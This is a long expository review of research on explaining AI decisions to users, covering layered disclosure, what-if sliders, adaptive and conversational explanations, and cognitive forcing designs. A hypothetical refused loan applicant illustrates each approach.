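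A study of 32 people that finds no effect could easily have missed a modest benefit, but there is also reason to expect little benefit. Someone who opens every layer reads as much as someone who sees everything at once, and has to click as well. Layers save reading only for people who stop early. The participants had good reason to read on because their task was to judge an AI system, whereas Ms A might stop after the verdict and read very little. Whether that counts as a success depends on what she needed to know.

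The rise in perceived learning is hard to interpret because opening a layer may help people organise what they read, or may only make them feel that they are working hard. Anik and Bunt tried to measure objective understanding by the accuracy of people's critiques, but found this limited because people drew different and equally defensible conclusions from the same information. They warn that the detailed explanations could have produced an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand a system better than they do.

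Participants also attended to some parts of the detailed explanations and passed over others, which fits the tendency to look for support for a first impression. The summaries had a different weakness, as they sometimes left people uncertain and doubtful about the system, though doubt may be more accurate than confidence for a reader who has seen only a few sentences about it.

Two studies at Georgia State University are more positive about disclosure in steps. In the doctoral dissertation *Operationalizing Transparency in AI Systems through Progressive Disclosure in User Interface Design*, Muralidhar (2025) designed more transparent interfaces for two products that generate text. Thirty people assessed the writing assistant Notion.ai. Fifty people, including doctors and medical students, took part in the study of Docus.ai, which gives medical advice.

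The writing assistant's explanations included highlighted keywords in the user's request and a word cloud. In one example, the system misunderstood the word "love" in a request about Atlanta as a place "to fall in love with". Muralidhar concludes that explanations should arrive gradually, in small chunks, and that their order matters. The studies relied on interviews and questionnaires, so they are better evidence that people like the approach than that it saves them effort.

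The dissertation also gives reasons to withhold detail that are unrelated to cognitive load. Users who see too much of how a text generator works might learn to game it, and giving a possible patient specific information about an illness carries risks. A bank could give the first reason for hiding its debt curve. Designers who hide detail for such reasons should not claim to be sparing readers effort.

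### Unopened layers and misleading summaries

The simplest way layering can fail is that readers never open the second layer. The interview study *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* recommends layered, user-controlled disclosure for people who are tired or short of time. It also reports that users often skip long texts and read only the first sentence. This finding supports keeping the first layer short, but it also suggests that many readers will read only that layer.

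People who look further may look only where they already suspect a problem. In an earlier experiment on an automated hiring system, with 39 people, Anik and Bunt compared a narrative about the training data with a list of questions that participants could consult. A project page on this work, *Does Explanation Presentation Format Affect How Users Assess and Understand AI?*, reports that the question format produced more targeted criticism and a stronger sense of control, but that participants investigated only what they already suspected and missed problems they had not thought to ask about.

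Ms A could miss a problem in the same way. Suppose her debt ratio is really 25% and a clerk typed 45%. She can't notice the mistake from "Declined, mainly because of debt", and if she knows she has some debts, she has no reason to press a button for more detail. She would catch it at once if the message read "Declined, mainly because your debt ratio is 45%". A designer choosing what to put on the first screen should therefore ask which facts the reader can correct, as well as which contributed most to the score.

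An accurate first layer can also mislead people through what it leaves out. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) points out that research has concentrated on making explanations easier to understand and has often overlooked how people read things into them that they do not contain. For example, people assumed that the E-meter's gauge was sensitive to context, although nothing in the display indicated this.

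Here the advice from software design conflicts with the advice from the E-meter studies. Springer and Whittaker suggest that people may benefit from simplified feedback at first, partly because it hides possible errors while they form a rough idea of how the system works. Nielsen says that prices, risks and anything else critical to a decision belong on the first level, because hiding a warning can lead to an incident, while hiding a convenience only adds a click. Simplified feedback does little harm in a tool that rates the mood of a diary entry. But a refused loan applicant may read one screen and then decide whether to appeal, so Nielsen's rule is safer for a bank. If the model is often wrong about people who score in the forties, Ms A should not have to reach the bottom layer to find out.

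Anik and Bunt propose labels that state what an explanation is for and what it cannot establish. For example, an explanation of training data might carry a note that it does not show whether any individual prediction is correct. The bank's label could be shorter: "This names the largest of six factors." It would add one line to the first layer and show Ms A that there is more to read.

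## How do exploratory interfaces work, and do people learn more from them?

In a layered explanation, the bank still writes everything Ms A can read. In an exploratory interface, she changes an input, the model runs again and she sees a new score, so she can get answers that nobody prepared. Studies of whether people learn more this way have conflicting results. The trials gave people different tasks, and the interactive version usually contained more information than the version it was compared with.

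### Sliders, curves and similar cases

Google's What-If Tool (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) combines most of the usual parts of an exploratory interface and lets people probe a model without writing code. It uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so it works with almost any model. A user selects a record, edits a value and reruns the model to see the new score and how much it changed.

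The running example is a neural network that predicts from US census data whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year. It gives one person with capital gains of $3,411 a score of 0.336, which means it predicts that they earn less than $50,000. When the user raises the gains to $20,000, the score rises to 0.991. The user might conclude that higher gains always raise the score.

The tool can also find the most similar person in the data whom the model put in the other category. This is also a counterfactual explanation, but it uses a real record instead of a hypothetical one. Here the closest match is slightly younger, works longer hours and has no capital gains, which contradicts the simple rule.

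The tool resolves the contradiction by running the model at ten evenly spaced values of one input, with the others held fixed, and drawing a line through the results. The line shows that the network treats small gains as a sign of low income, but doesn't treat large gains or no gains that way. Someone who had tried only the one edit would have learned a false rule.

To find similar cases, the tool measures the distance between two people on each input and, by default, adds up these distances. For a number, the distance is the difference between their values divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people typically differ on that input. For a category, such as occupation, the distance is zero if the two people match. Otherwise, it is the chance that two random records would match.

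Suppose the standard deviation of debt ratios at Ms A's bank is 10 percentage points. One approved applicant differs from her only in having a ratio of 24%, which gives a distance of 21/10 = 2.1. Another has a ratio of 35% and an average payment record, one standard deviation better than hers, so the distance is 1 + 1 = 2. The tool would show her the second applicant, even though she can't change her payment record, because the formula doesn't account for which differences an applicant can change.

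*Gamut* (Hohman, Head and colleagues, 2019) is a tool for only generalized additive models, which Abdul and colleagues also used. In these models the prediction is a sum of curves, so a curve in Gamut is part of the model itself, whereas a curve in the What-If Tool is a set of measurements taken from outside the model.

Before building it, Hohman and colleagues interviewed nine machine learning researchers and practitioners about what they would want to ask a model. The resulting list has six items:

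- what contributed to one prediction
- what distinguishes several cases
- what would happen if an input changed
- which cases are similar
- where the model is unreliable
- which inputs matter most overall

Sliders don't show whether a prediction is reliable. If a house-price model learned mostly from older homes worth $100,000 to $300,000, a user can still use the sliders to describe a new house worth $400,000 and get a confident-looking number.

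Gamut links a view of the curves, a breakdown of one prediction and a table of the data. Linking global and local views is useful because an average can hide what happens to one person. In the version of Ms A's bank with an extra rule, applicants lose 6 more points if their debt ratio is above 40% and their payment record is worse than average. If half of all applicants have such a record, the average curve falls by an extra 3 points at 40%, but Ms A's own curve falls by an extra 6. Drawing her curve over the average one would show the difference.

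### Changing the model instead of the input

Input sliders make little sense for images such as medical scans. SemanticLens, which Labarta and colleagues use to demonstrate their X-SYS design, instead lets users change the image-processing network itself. It treats the network as a collection of components that each respond to particular things.

The global view is a map that places components with similar meanings close together, and users can search it in ordinary words. In one network, a search for "pasta" finds a component for carbonara, with one for dough nearby. A search for "watermark" can reveal that a model has learned to rely on marks unrelated to a picture's content.

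The local view ranks the components by how much they contributed to one prediction and lets the user turn each up or down:

a′ = a(1 + m)

Here a is how strongly the component responds to the image, and m is the user's setting, between −1 and 1. Setting m to −1 switches the component off, and setting it to 1 doubles its response.

In one demonstration, a model misclassifies a picture of a melanoma that also contains the word "regular". The component that contributed most to its answer responds to text, and when the user switches that component off, the answer changes to melanoma. A heat map could have shown that the model was sensitive to the text, but switching off the component shows that it caused the error. Labarta and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested whether such systems improve users' understanding.

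### What has to run behind the screen

Labarta and colleagues cite research on human-computer interaction showing that a system has to respond within about a second to avoid interrupting the user's train of thought. They also list what a system needs in order to support various user actions. Applied to the bank's page, the list might look like this:

| What Ms A does | What the bank's system needs |
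|---|---|
| Moves a slider | A new score within about a second and a check that the setting is possible |
| Compares herself with another applicant | The same versions of the model and the data for both |
| Switches from a table to a curve | The same underlying figures in both views |
| Comes back a month later | A record of what she did and access to the model that refused her |

The bank's linear model is fast because it needs only six multiplications. Other explanation methods can take far longer, and the computation they need varies by orders of magnitude. SemanticLens does the slow work in advance, including preparing the pictures that show what each component responds to, so only light calculations remain when the user makes a request.

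The What-If Tool is fast because it keeps the data in the memory of the user's own computer. This also protects sensitive records, but an ordinary laptop of the time could handle only about 100,000 table rows or 2,000 small images.

Fast responses can still confuse people. In an early version of the What-If Tool, changing the score needed for a positive decision immediately rearranged a display of data points. Users found the constant movement and the delay confusing, even though designers usually recommend this kind of linking. Wexler and colleagues replaced the display with simpler tables and charts, which users liked much better.

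The system has to keep the version of the model that made the decision. Suppose the bank retrains its model a week after refusing Ms A. If her page uses the new model, her unchanged application might score 49 instead of 46, and she would have good reason to doubt everything else on the page. Labarta and colleagues also point out that the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to log their operation automatically, so that auditors can reconstruct what happened.

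A log of Ms A's own experiments is more sensitive. It would let her return to an earlier attempt, but it could also show the bank how small a loan she was prepared to accept.

### Six sliders and 15,625 settings

If Ms A moves the debt slider from 45% to 25% and changes nothing else, her score rises from 46 to 60. She learns this in a few seconds. But six inputs with five settings each give 5⁶ = 15,625 possible combinations, and trying them all at one per second would take over four hours.

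The result of moving several sliders at once is also hard to interpret. If she sets the debt ratio to 30% and the loan to the average size, her score rises by 12.5 points to 58.5, but the screen doesn't show that 10.5 of those points came from the debt ratio and 2 from the loan. Changing one input at a time avoids this problem and leaves only 24 alternatives to her actual application.

People seem to discover this strategy themselves. Panigrahi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, had 24 people try mock-up explanations of a model that identifies birds. The explanations were heat maps, lists of important features and matching image patches. Each came in a static version and three interactive ones:

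- With filtering, a slider hid or showed the less important parts.
- With overlays, pointing at part of the explanation showed the name or position of the matching body part.
- With counterfactuals, six menus changed the bird's features, such as the colour of its wing, and the prediction and explanation changed with them.

Two options in each of six menus give 64 possible birds. Half the participants found these counterfactuals overwhelming, and 11 struggled to tell which change caused which effect. In 61 of 72 trials, participants changed one feature at a time and reset it before trying another. People generally preferred overlays to the static version and the counterfactuals. One said that overlays added information that "doesn't feel like more information", presumably because the explanation itself stayed the same.

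But 20 of the 24 also found the counterfactuals useful for understanding the model's reasoning more broadly. Six used them to work out what a confusing static chart meant. For example, one person changed the colour of a body part, watched the bars move and understood why the chart had crossed out some features. Participants' ratings of how well they understood the model did not differ significantly between the versions. They had only about two minutes with each explanation, though, and some wanted more time.

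Panigrahi and colleagues recommend letting users make one edit at a time, limiting the number of possible edits, and starting with a static view that is useful by itself. This is good advice for Ms A's actual bank, where each input adds its own points regardless of the others. It works less well with the extra 6-point rule, because a page that allowed only single edits could not show her how two changes combine. Under that rule, her score would start at 40. Lowering her debt ratio to 25% would add 20 points and an average payment record would add 15, so she might expect 35 points from both. She would get only 29, because either change alone removes the same 6-point penalty.

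### Understanding a model and judging a case

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) ran the trial most favourable to exploration, reported in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*. They built a linear model that sorted applicants to a US master's programme into four groups, from strong reject to strong accept, based on 15 facts about each applicant. The 199 participants came from Mechanical Turk, and most knew little about algorithms.

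Some participants could change the facts about an applicant and see the resulting decision, while others could only browse 20 fixed applicants. Some people in each group also saw a bar chart of how the facts added up to the decision, which made four groups. A fifth group saw only a list of the facts the model considered. The figures below are the paper's statistical estimates.

| What people had | Correct answers (out of 12) | Minutes with the tool and the test | Self-reported understanding (out of 7) |
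|---|---|---|---|
| List of facts only | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Fixed applicants | 5.2 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| Fixed applicants and bar chart | 6.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 |
| Adjustable applicants | 6.9 | 10.0 | 5.3 |
| Adjustable applicants and bar chart | 7.5 | 11.9 | 5.4 |

People who could probe the model without seeing inside it did better than people who saw its workings but could change nothing. Cheng and colleagues report that interaction raised scores by two questions and took 4.75 minutes longer. The differences between the group averages are slightly smaller, about 1.5 to 1.8 questions and a little over four minutes, apparently because the published comparison counts people who had only a list as static users. Education and technical literacy made no difference to how well each kind of interface worked, and none of the interfaces changed people's trust in the algorithm.

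The gain in understanding is real, but interaction itself may not have caused all of it. People who could adjust the applicants spent 60–70% longer on the task, and the extra time may explain some of the benefit. They could also see how the model treated any applicant they invented, not just 20. Some test questions resembled what the sliders do, such as whether raising an applicant's verbal or mathematics score would help more.

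*Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* (Liu, Lai and Tan, 2021) tests whether exploration helps people make better decisions. Participants predicted whether defendants would break the terms of their release before trial, whether defendants would reoffend within two years, or which profession a short biography described. Each task had 1,296 participants. Some saw the AI's prediction with the important features or words coloured, and others could also edit the defendant's details or delete words and see how the prediction changed.

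The interactive version did not make people's decisions more accurate or reduce overreliance. In the pretrial task, the people who had it throughout agreed with the AI's wrong predictions most often, though the difference from the static version was not significant. In both tasks about defendants, they still found the help more useful than people with the static version did. The interactive sessions took 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the others.

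In the two tasks about defendants, the researchers asked people which features had influenced their decisions most. In the reoffending task, people who had used the interactive version named race and sex more often. In the pretrial task, they named age and type of offence more often and previous convictions less often. Liu and colleagues suspect that exploration can reinforce existing biases, although race did help predict reoffending in their data. For example, someone who believes that young defendants are dangerous can move the age slider, see the predicted risk rise and take this as confirmation.

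The two trials are compatible because they measured different things. Moving a slider shows how the model responds, which is what Cheng and colleagues tested people on, but not whether the model is right about a particular defendant. Similarly, in the apartment experiments, seeing a model's weights helped people predict its output but not correct its mistakes. Ms A wants to know how to get a loan next year, which depends on the bank's model, so the admissions trial is the better guide to her case. A loan officer deciding whether the model has misjudged her has a task more like predicting what defendants would do.

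### The same information with more control

*Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment designed to separate the effect of control from that of extra information. Most earlier studies either had no comparison group or compared a static explanation with an interactive one that could reveal more about the model. If the interactive group learned more, the cause could have been either the control or the extra information.

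They describe the earlier evidence as mixed. According to their summary, a 2023 review by Astrid Bertrand and colleagues found inconsistent effects on understanding, performance, cognitive load and overreliance. The few experiments were hard to compare because they used different explanations and defined interactivity differently. In a 2022 experiment on insurance by Clara Bove and colleagues, an interactive display left people more satisfied but did not improve their objective understanding. Its interactivity was limited to ranking and displaying the relevant features, and people could not change them.

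Anik and Bunt had already tried to keep the information equal in their experiment with 39 people on an automated hiring system. The story and the list of questions contained the same facts about the training data and, according to *Does Explanation Presentation Format Affect How Users Assess and Understand AI?*, were matched for reading level and approximate length. People who read the story connected several problems and criticised the system as a whole. Anik and Bunt (2024) report in the abstract of *Supporting User Critiques of AI Systems via Training Dataset Explanations* that the format also affected how accurate the criticisms were. But people with the list saw only the answers they asked for, so they may not have read all the same facts.

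Kölmel and colleagues used counterfactual explanations. Their 64 participants studied an invented dataset with six features, A to F, and had to find out which features influenced the outcome, F. A, B and C did, while D and E were related only to each other. Naming the features with letters kept people from relying on what they already believed about loans or medicine.

Participants had 30 minutes to examine ten cases. For each case, they could ask as often as they liked for a set of ten counterfactuals. The program searched for counterfactuals with the lowest value of

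Σᵢ wᵢ |xᵢ − originalᵢ| / rangeᵢ + penalty

The sum measures how far a counterfactual is from the original case, with each feature's change divided by its range. The weight wᵢ sets how expensive it is to change that feature. The penalty is 100 if the prediction stays the same and 0 if it changes. The three groups differed only in who set the weights:

- In the fixed group, every feature had the same weight throughout.
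- In the randomised group, the system chose new weights for every request, with a 15% chance of excluding each feature altogether.
- In the user-controlled group, people set the weights with sliders and could exclude any feature.

Kölmel and colleagues expected the randomised version to work best, because it offered variety without asking people to operate anything.

| Average result | Fixed | Randomised | User-controlled |
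|---|---|---|---|
| Objective understanding (out of 10) | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-reported understanding (out of 7) | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Confidence in the answer about features (out of 7) | 4.55 | 4.19 | 4.00 |
| Satisfaction with the explanations (out of 7) | 4.60 | 4.79 | 4.88 |
| Mental demand (NASA-TLX) | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 |
| Frustration (NASA-TLX) | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |
| Seconds spent per case | 65 | 114 | 52 |

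Objective understanding, confidence and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. People with the sliders explored about twice as much as the fixed group, measured by how many cases they selected and sets they requested. They also reported more mental demand and frustration, and rated their understanding lower. The randomised group spent the longest on each case, perhaps because people were looking for a reason behind the random settings.

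People with the sliders excluded features a third of the times they could. Kölmel and colleagues think they did this to simplify the task. Excluding a feature could also be a sensible experiment, since a user who excludes feature C and still gets counterfactuals has learned that the prediction can change without it.

The researchers suggest that an illusion of explanatory depth may explain why the fixed group rated their own understanding higher. The evidence for this is weak, because people who rate their understanding just above the middle of the scale and score 7.7 out of 10 do not look very overconfident. The sliders may instead have made the people who used them more aware of how much they hadn't tried.

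The fixed version probably did not offer equal information. People in that group could request as many sets as they wanted, but every request used the same weights, and on average they requested only about one set per case selected. A rough calculation from the averages suggests they saw about 30 sets, while each of the other groups saw more than 70. They also couldn't ask what would happen if a particular feature had to stay the same. But this difference doesn't strengthen the case for giving users control, because the fixed group did just as well with less information and less effort.

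The experiment had other limits that could have hidden a benefit. All the participants studied technical subjects, and nearly half studied computer science. They had only five candidate features to consider and half an hour to study them, so many could probably have found the answer with any interface. Kölmel and colleagues accept that such a simple setting may have limited the benefit of control. Scores were high in all three groups, although they had some room to differ, since pure guessing would probably have scored a little under five. But with about 21 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a one-point difference.

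The sliders were also unusual because they changed the settings of a program that searched for explanations, so users had to understand that program as well as the model. Ms A's sliders change facts about her application, and her score responds directly. The paper also describes the effect of its sliders inconsistently. In one passage, a higher setting makes the program less likely to change a feature. In another, the highest setting gives the feature a weight close to zero, which in the formula means almost no penalty for changing it. If the instructions and the program disagreed in the same way, some of the frustration would have come from sliders that worked backwards.

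The experiment is therefore good evidence that adding controls to an explanation can make people work harder without teaching them anything. It is weaker evidence about simple what-if sliders, which Cheng and colleagues found helpful.

### Can guidance make exploration worth the effort?

Shneiderman argues for exploration mainly as a way to prevent surprise before a decision, and these trials hardly test that argument. Participants in the admissions and defendant trials answered questions about strangers, and the laboratory trial used letters. None of the participants tried out their own application before submitting it, which is where he expects exploration to help most. The trials are evidence against a broader claim that more control always improves understanding.

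Exploration seems to work best for people who have something specific to find out. In one example from the reports on the What-If Tool, a machine learning researcher loaded 2,000 records and noticed that the curve for one input was flat in every case. A previously unnoticed bug had kept that input from reaching the model.

In another case, students at MIT trained a model to imitate Boston police officers' decisions about whether to search or frisk people they had stopped. The students expected age, gender and race to matter. But for many records, the most similar case with the opposite outcome differed only in the date, the time and the officer's ID number. The students concluded that the officer was the most important input.

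The tool's developers chose these success stories, and the users had technical skills and plenty of time. Wexler and colleagues had hoped to reach journalists and activists too, but found the tool mostly suited people with some experience of machine learning. Still, the students made their discovery because the program showed them a comparison they hadn't planned to make, not by moving sliders freely.

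Free exploration helps people less when they don't know what to try. In Liu and colleagues' pilot study, participants either hardly touched the controls or used them excessively. One said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do", and asked for examples. The researchers added a video of someone using the controls and a counter that reminded people to use them. The main trial still found no improvement in decisions, but the counter reminded people to use the controls without suggesting what they could find out with them.

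Kölmel and colleagues suggest more specific guidance, such as short notes on what each action can test, sensible starting settings, and example questions that direct people to informative settings. On Ms A's page, each question could move the relevant sliders into place and let her adjust them from there:

1. "What debt ratio would be enough if nothing else changed?" The answer is 25%.
2. "What if you also borrowed less?" With an average-sized loan, a ratio of 27% is enough.
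3. "Would correcting your payment record be enough?" It would not.

These questions cover the main things Ms A might want to know, so she does not have to search thousands of combinations. They also address the problem with the list of questions in the hiring experiment, where people missed what they had not thought to ask. The set would be even better with a question about the model's weak points, such as how often it is wrong about people with scores near hers.

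With guided exploration, the bank would choose the questions and could leave out any that made its model look bad, so Ms A should also be able to move the sliders freely. None of the trials described here compared guided exploration with free exploration, so the benefit of guidance is still a guess. A fair test would also need a third group that received the guided group's answers on a printed page, since three good answers may be all that most people need.

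## Who should choose the level of detail, the user or the system?

Layered pages and sliders both leave Ms A to decide how much explanation she gets, which works only if she is willing to look for it. The bank could instead have software choose the amount of detail for each applicant, or let Ms A ask for what she wants in ordinary words. Some researchers have deliberately made people do extra work, because someone who gets everything at once may follow an AI system without thinking.

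### Who clicks?

Need for cognition is a personality trait, measured with a short questionnaire, that describes how much a person seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) had 142 people choose the better of two exercise plans for fictional clients, sometimes with an AI system's suggestion hidden behind a button. People with a high need for cognition opened the suggestion 52% of the time, and people with a low one 21%.

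The 21% may be a poor guide to how many applicants would open a second layer of explanation. The button hid the AI's answer, so people who ignored it still had to solve the problem themselves. The bank's page already shows the verdict, so applicants who don't click see it with very little reasoning.

The difference between people with a high and a low need for cognition may disappear when nobody has to click to see an explanation. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications. Some had no AI, some saw an AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy, and the rest also saw one of four types of explanation: similar applicants, feature attributions, a rule or counterfactuals. The explanations were always on the screen. Among people who saw them, those with a high need for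 cognition were no more accurate than those with a low need, and did not find the task easier. Both groups said the explanation influenced their decisions more than the AI's prediction and confidence, although Cau and Spano had expected people with a low need for cognition to skip it.

Earlier work on music recommenders found a similar contrast. When listeners had to open the explanations themselves, the explanations raised the confidence of people with a low need for cognition and lowered that of people with a high one. In a follow-up study with explanations always visible, the trait made no difference. It may mostly affect whether people open an explanation, and have less effect on what they get out of it. In at least one exception, a nutrition study, people with a high need for cognition learned more from explanations that everyone could see.

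People want different explanations, so showing everybody the same one doesn't settle the matter. Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, had people rate six styles of explanation in written scenarios, such as a bank refusing a 67-year-old retiree a loan to renovate her home. Explanations that compare a decision with an alternative were not the favourites overall, although researchers often recommend them as natural for people. The ratings varied with the person, the situation and how demanding people found the explanation. The ratings measure how much people valued the explanations, not how well they understood them.

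### Letting the system choose

An adaptive explanation changes to suit its reader. The software behind it runs a loop:

1. Estimate what the reader knows, what they want to do and how hard they are working.
2. Pick the content and the amount of detail.
3. Observe what the reader does next.
4. Update the estimate and pick again.

Suppose the bank assumes that 60% of applicants know what a debt ratio is. Applicants who know the term open its definition 10% of the time, and the others open it 50% of the time. If Ms A opens the definition, the chance that she already knew the term falls to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.20), or 23%, and the page can explain the next term without waiting for a click. If she leaves it closed, the chance rises to 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.20), or 73%.

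Now suppose Ms A rarely clicks on anything, and would open the definition only 20% of the time even if she needed it. Leaving it closed then raises the estimate only from 60% to 63%. The system therefore learns least from clicks about the people who would benefit most from having it choose for them. This is one reason researchers want to estimate load live from people's eyes or brain activity, despite the difficulties.

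The main argument for adapting the level of detail to the user's knowledge comes from teaching. Beginners learn more from a fully worked solution than from solving the problem alone, but this advantage shrinks as they gain experience and can reverse. Cognitive load theorists call this the expertise reversal effect. An expert who already has a method in long-term memory must still read the guidance and match it to what they know, which uses working memory without helping them. A note explaining that −14 compares Ms A with the average applicant would help her, but a loan officer who reads 40 such tables a day would have to skip it every time.

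Designers of explanations are applying this effect from classrooms. That is reasonable because the limit on working memory is the same, although an officer can skip a sentence more easily than a student can skip a lesson.

Buçinca and colleagues built one of the few systems that chose the help for each decision, and they tested it on people. They used offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which action works best in each situation. "Offline" means that the program learned from records of past decisions instead of experimenting on people while they used it.

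The situation, or state, had five parts: the person's need for cognition (low or high), which of four concepts the question turned on (such as safety), whether the AI was right about it, how well the person had done on that concept so far, and how well they had done on three opening questions. With two values for everything except the concept, this gave 64 states. In each one, the program could choose among four actions:

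- no help
- an explanation without a recommendation
- a recommendation with an explanation
- a button that revealed the recommendation and explanation

The reward was

r = (1 − λ)p + λd

Here p is 1 if the person answered the current question correctly, and d is 1 if they later answered a question on the same concept correctly without help. With λ at 0, the program optimized only for correct current decisions, so its value for each kind of help was how often people in that state had succeeded with it. With λ at 1, it optimized only for learning. The training data came from the 142 people choosing exercise plans, who had each answered 24 questions with varying help. This gave only about 13 answers for each combination of state and action.

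In experiments with 316 and 964 new participants, both groups made more correct decisions with the policy trained for accuracy than when every question came with a recommendation and an explanation. In the larger experiment, the policy also did better than one that chose the help at random, so variety alone did not cause the improvement. In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition were correct 75% of the time with the policy, compared with 71.4% for the AI alone and 59% for people alone. In the second, people with a low need for cognition were correct 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the AI.

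The weakness is the third part of the state, which recorded whether the AI was right. The program learned to withhold help when the AI was wrong. A bank doesn't know which of its predictions are wrong, or it would correct them. A real system would have to use the AI's confidence as a rough substitute, and each confident mistake would reduce the gain. Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that this part is unrealistic.

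Learning was harder to improve. The policy trained for learning beat the accuracy policy only among people with a low need for cognition, and only in the smaller experiment. In the larger one, this group learned more from explanations alone than from explanations with recommendations, but they also made more mistakes when the AI was wrong. Its explanations in those cases were true but irrelevant, and people apparently thought about them and found them convincing.

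Whoever sets the program's reward decides what help readers get. Changing λ in the reward from 0 to 1 changed which help the program preferred, especially for people with a low need for cognition. A bank could replace p in the reward with "the applicant did not appeal", and the same method would learn which explanations discourage people from appealing.

### Settling it in conversation

If Ms A could ask for what she needs, she could avoid hunting through a page or having software guess. *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that answers typed questions about a model. A language model translates each question into a command in a small programming language, and ordinary code runs the command.

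One question in their example is how a diabetes model's predictions for patients over 30 would change if their body mass index (BMI) rose by 10. The translation chains three operations: filter the data to patients over 30, raise BMI by 10, and predict. The share of these patients predicted to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%. When the user then asks how important BMI is for "the over thirty group", the system answers for the same patients, because the language has an operation that looks up the last filter in the conversation.

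The code inserts the results into prepared sentences, so the language model cannot make up numbers. It can still translate a question into the wrong command. The best version produced exactly the right command for 64% to 77% of test questions, depending on the dataset, and for at most about half of those whose structure was not in its training data. If a wrong command runs, the user gets a correct answer to a different question. The replies reduce this danger by restating the group and the change they describe, so an attentive user can notice the mismatch.

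The user steers the conversation, but the system still makes some choices. When someone asks which inputs mattered, the system computes several feature attributions using LIME and SHAP, randomly alters the inputs that each one ranks highest, and keeps the attribution whose top inputs change the prediction most. It chooses by fidelity to the model and doesn't try to judge what the user can follow.

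Slack and colleagues compared the system with a point-and-click dashboard. They asked 45 healthcare workers and 13 people trained in machine learning ten questions about the diabetes model, five with each tool.

| Result | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions attempted | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers: attempted questions answered correctly | 66.1% | 91.8% |
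| Machine learning group: questions attempted | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Machine learning group: attempted questions answered correctly | 62.5% | 100% |
| Median time per question | 158.8 seconds | 76.3 seconds |

Much of the advantage came from avoiding navigation. Nearly half the mistakes with the dashboard were on two questions about the most important inputs for one patient, where people had to find the right tab, select the patient and rank the inputs. Typing the question removed those steps and so reduced extraneous load. But every question had an answer to look up, and nobody had to decide whether the model was right about a patient.

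He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) tested that kind of decision in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*. Their 306 participants judged ten loan applicants, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group got only the advice. The others could also consult five explanation methods through a dashboard, a chatbot with prepared options, a chatbot that also compared the explanations with the three facts each person had named as decisive, or an assistant running on GPT-4, a language model now several generations old.

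| What people had | Minutes | Final accuracy | Switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one | Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 22 | 62% | 35% | 57% |
| Dashboard | 34 | 65% | 50% | 29% |
| Chatbot with options | 52 | 67% | 60% | 23% |
| Chatbot with comparisons | 45 | 64% | 52% | 26% |
| GPT-4 assistant | 62 | 63% | 48% | 11% |

Every interface made people abandon more of their correct answers, and the GPT-4 assistant, which allowed the freest conversation, had the largest effect. People who used it kept only 11% of the correct answers that the AI disputed. They spent nearly three times as long as people with no explanations, but their final accuracy was about the same, with no significant difference.

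In their abstract, He and colleagues say that conversation led to better understanding than the dashboard, but they found no significant difference in their tests. The GPT-4 group did significantly worse on the one objective measure, which compared the three facts people said they had used with the facts that mattered most to the model. This is a strange test of understanding, because someone who understood the model but disagreed with it would score badly.

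The researchers suspect that fluent answers gave people an illusion of explanatory depth, so they felt they understood the system and trusted it. Self-reported understanding did go along with overreliance, which fits, but the researchers did not measure the illusion directly. The design may also have contributed, because people had to view at least two explanations per applicant before moving on, and each one that supported the AI's answer was another reason to accept it. A chatbot like Slack and colleagues' looks useful for Ms A, who wants to know what the model did, but this study is a strong reason for caution about giving one to the loan officer reviewing her case.

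### Adding effort on purpose

Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt a quick judgement before it becomes a decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied these techniques, known as cognitive forcing functions, to AI advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the forcing designs, people had to press a button to see its suggestion, answer before seeing it and then revise, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how often they picked the right ingredient to remove.

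| What people had | All questions | Questions where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion and explanation at once | 56% | 8% |
| Forcing designs | 57% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of people who answered correctly when the AI was wrong, but they still did much worse on those questions than people without an AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. If a quarter of the questions had wrong suggestions, the averages imply that forcing would have lowered accuracy by about five percentage points when the AI was right. Whether forcing is worthwhile depends on which mistakes do the most harm. People also found the forcing designs more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

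The study is often cited as showing that forcing mainly helps people with a high need for cognition, which was true on only one of two measures. On the complete task, which included choosing the replacement, their success rate when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%, while the other group's rise from 3% to 6% could have been chance. For spotting the ingredient, the two groups gained almost equally (8% to 29%, and 9% to 26%).

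A later experiment had less success with effortful designs. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) gave 108 people 20 questions about meals for people with diabetes. People answered each question alone, again after seeing an AI's suggestion, and a third time with one of six kinds of support. When the AI contradicted a correct first answer, people switched to a wrong one in 94 of 203 cases.

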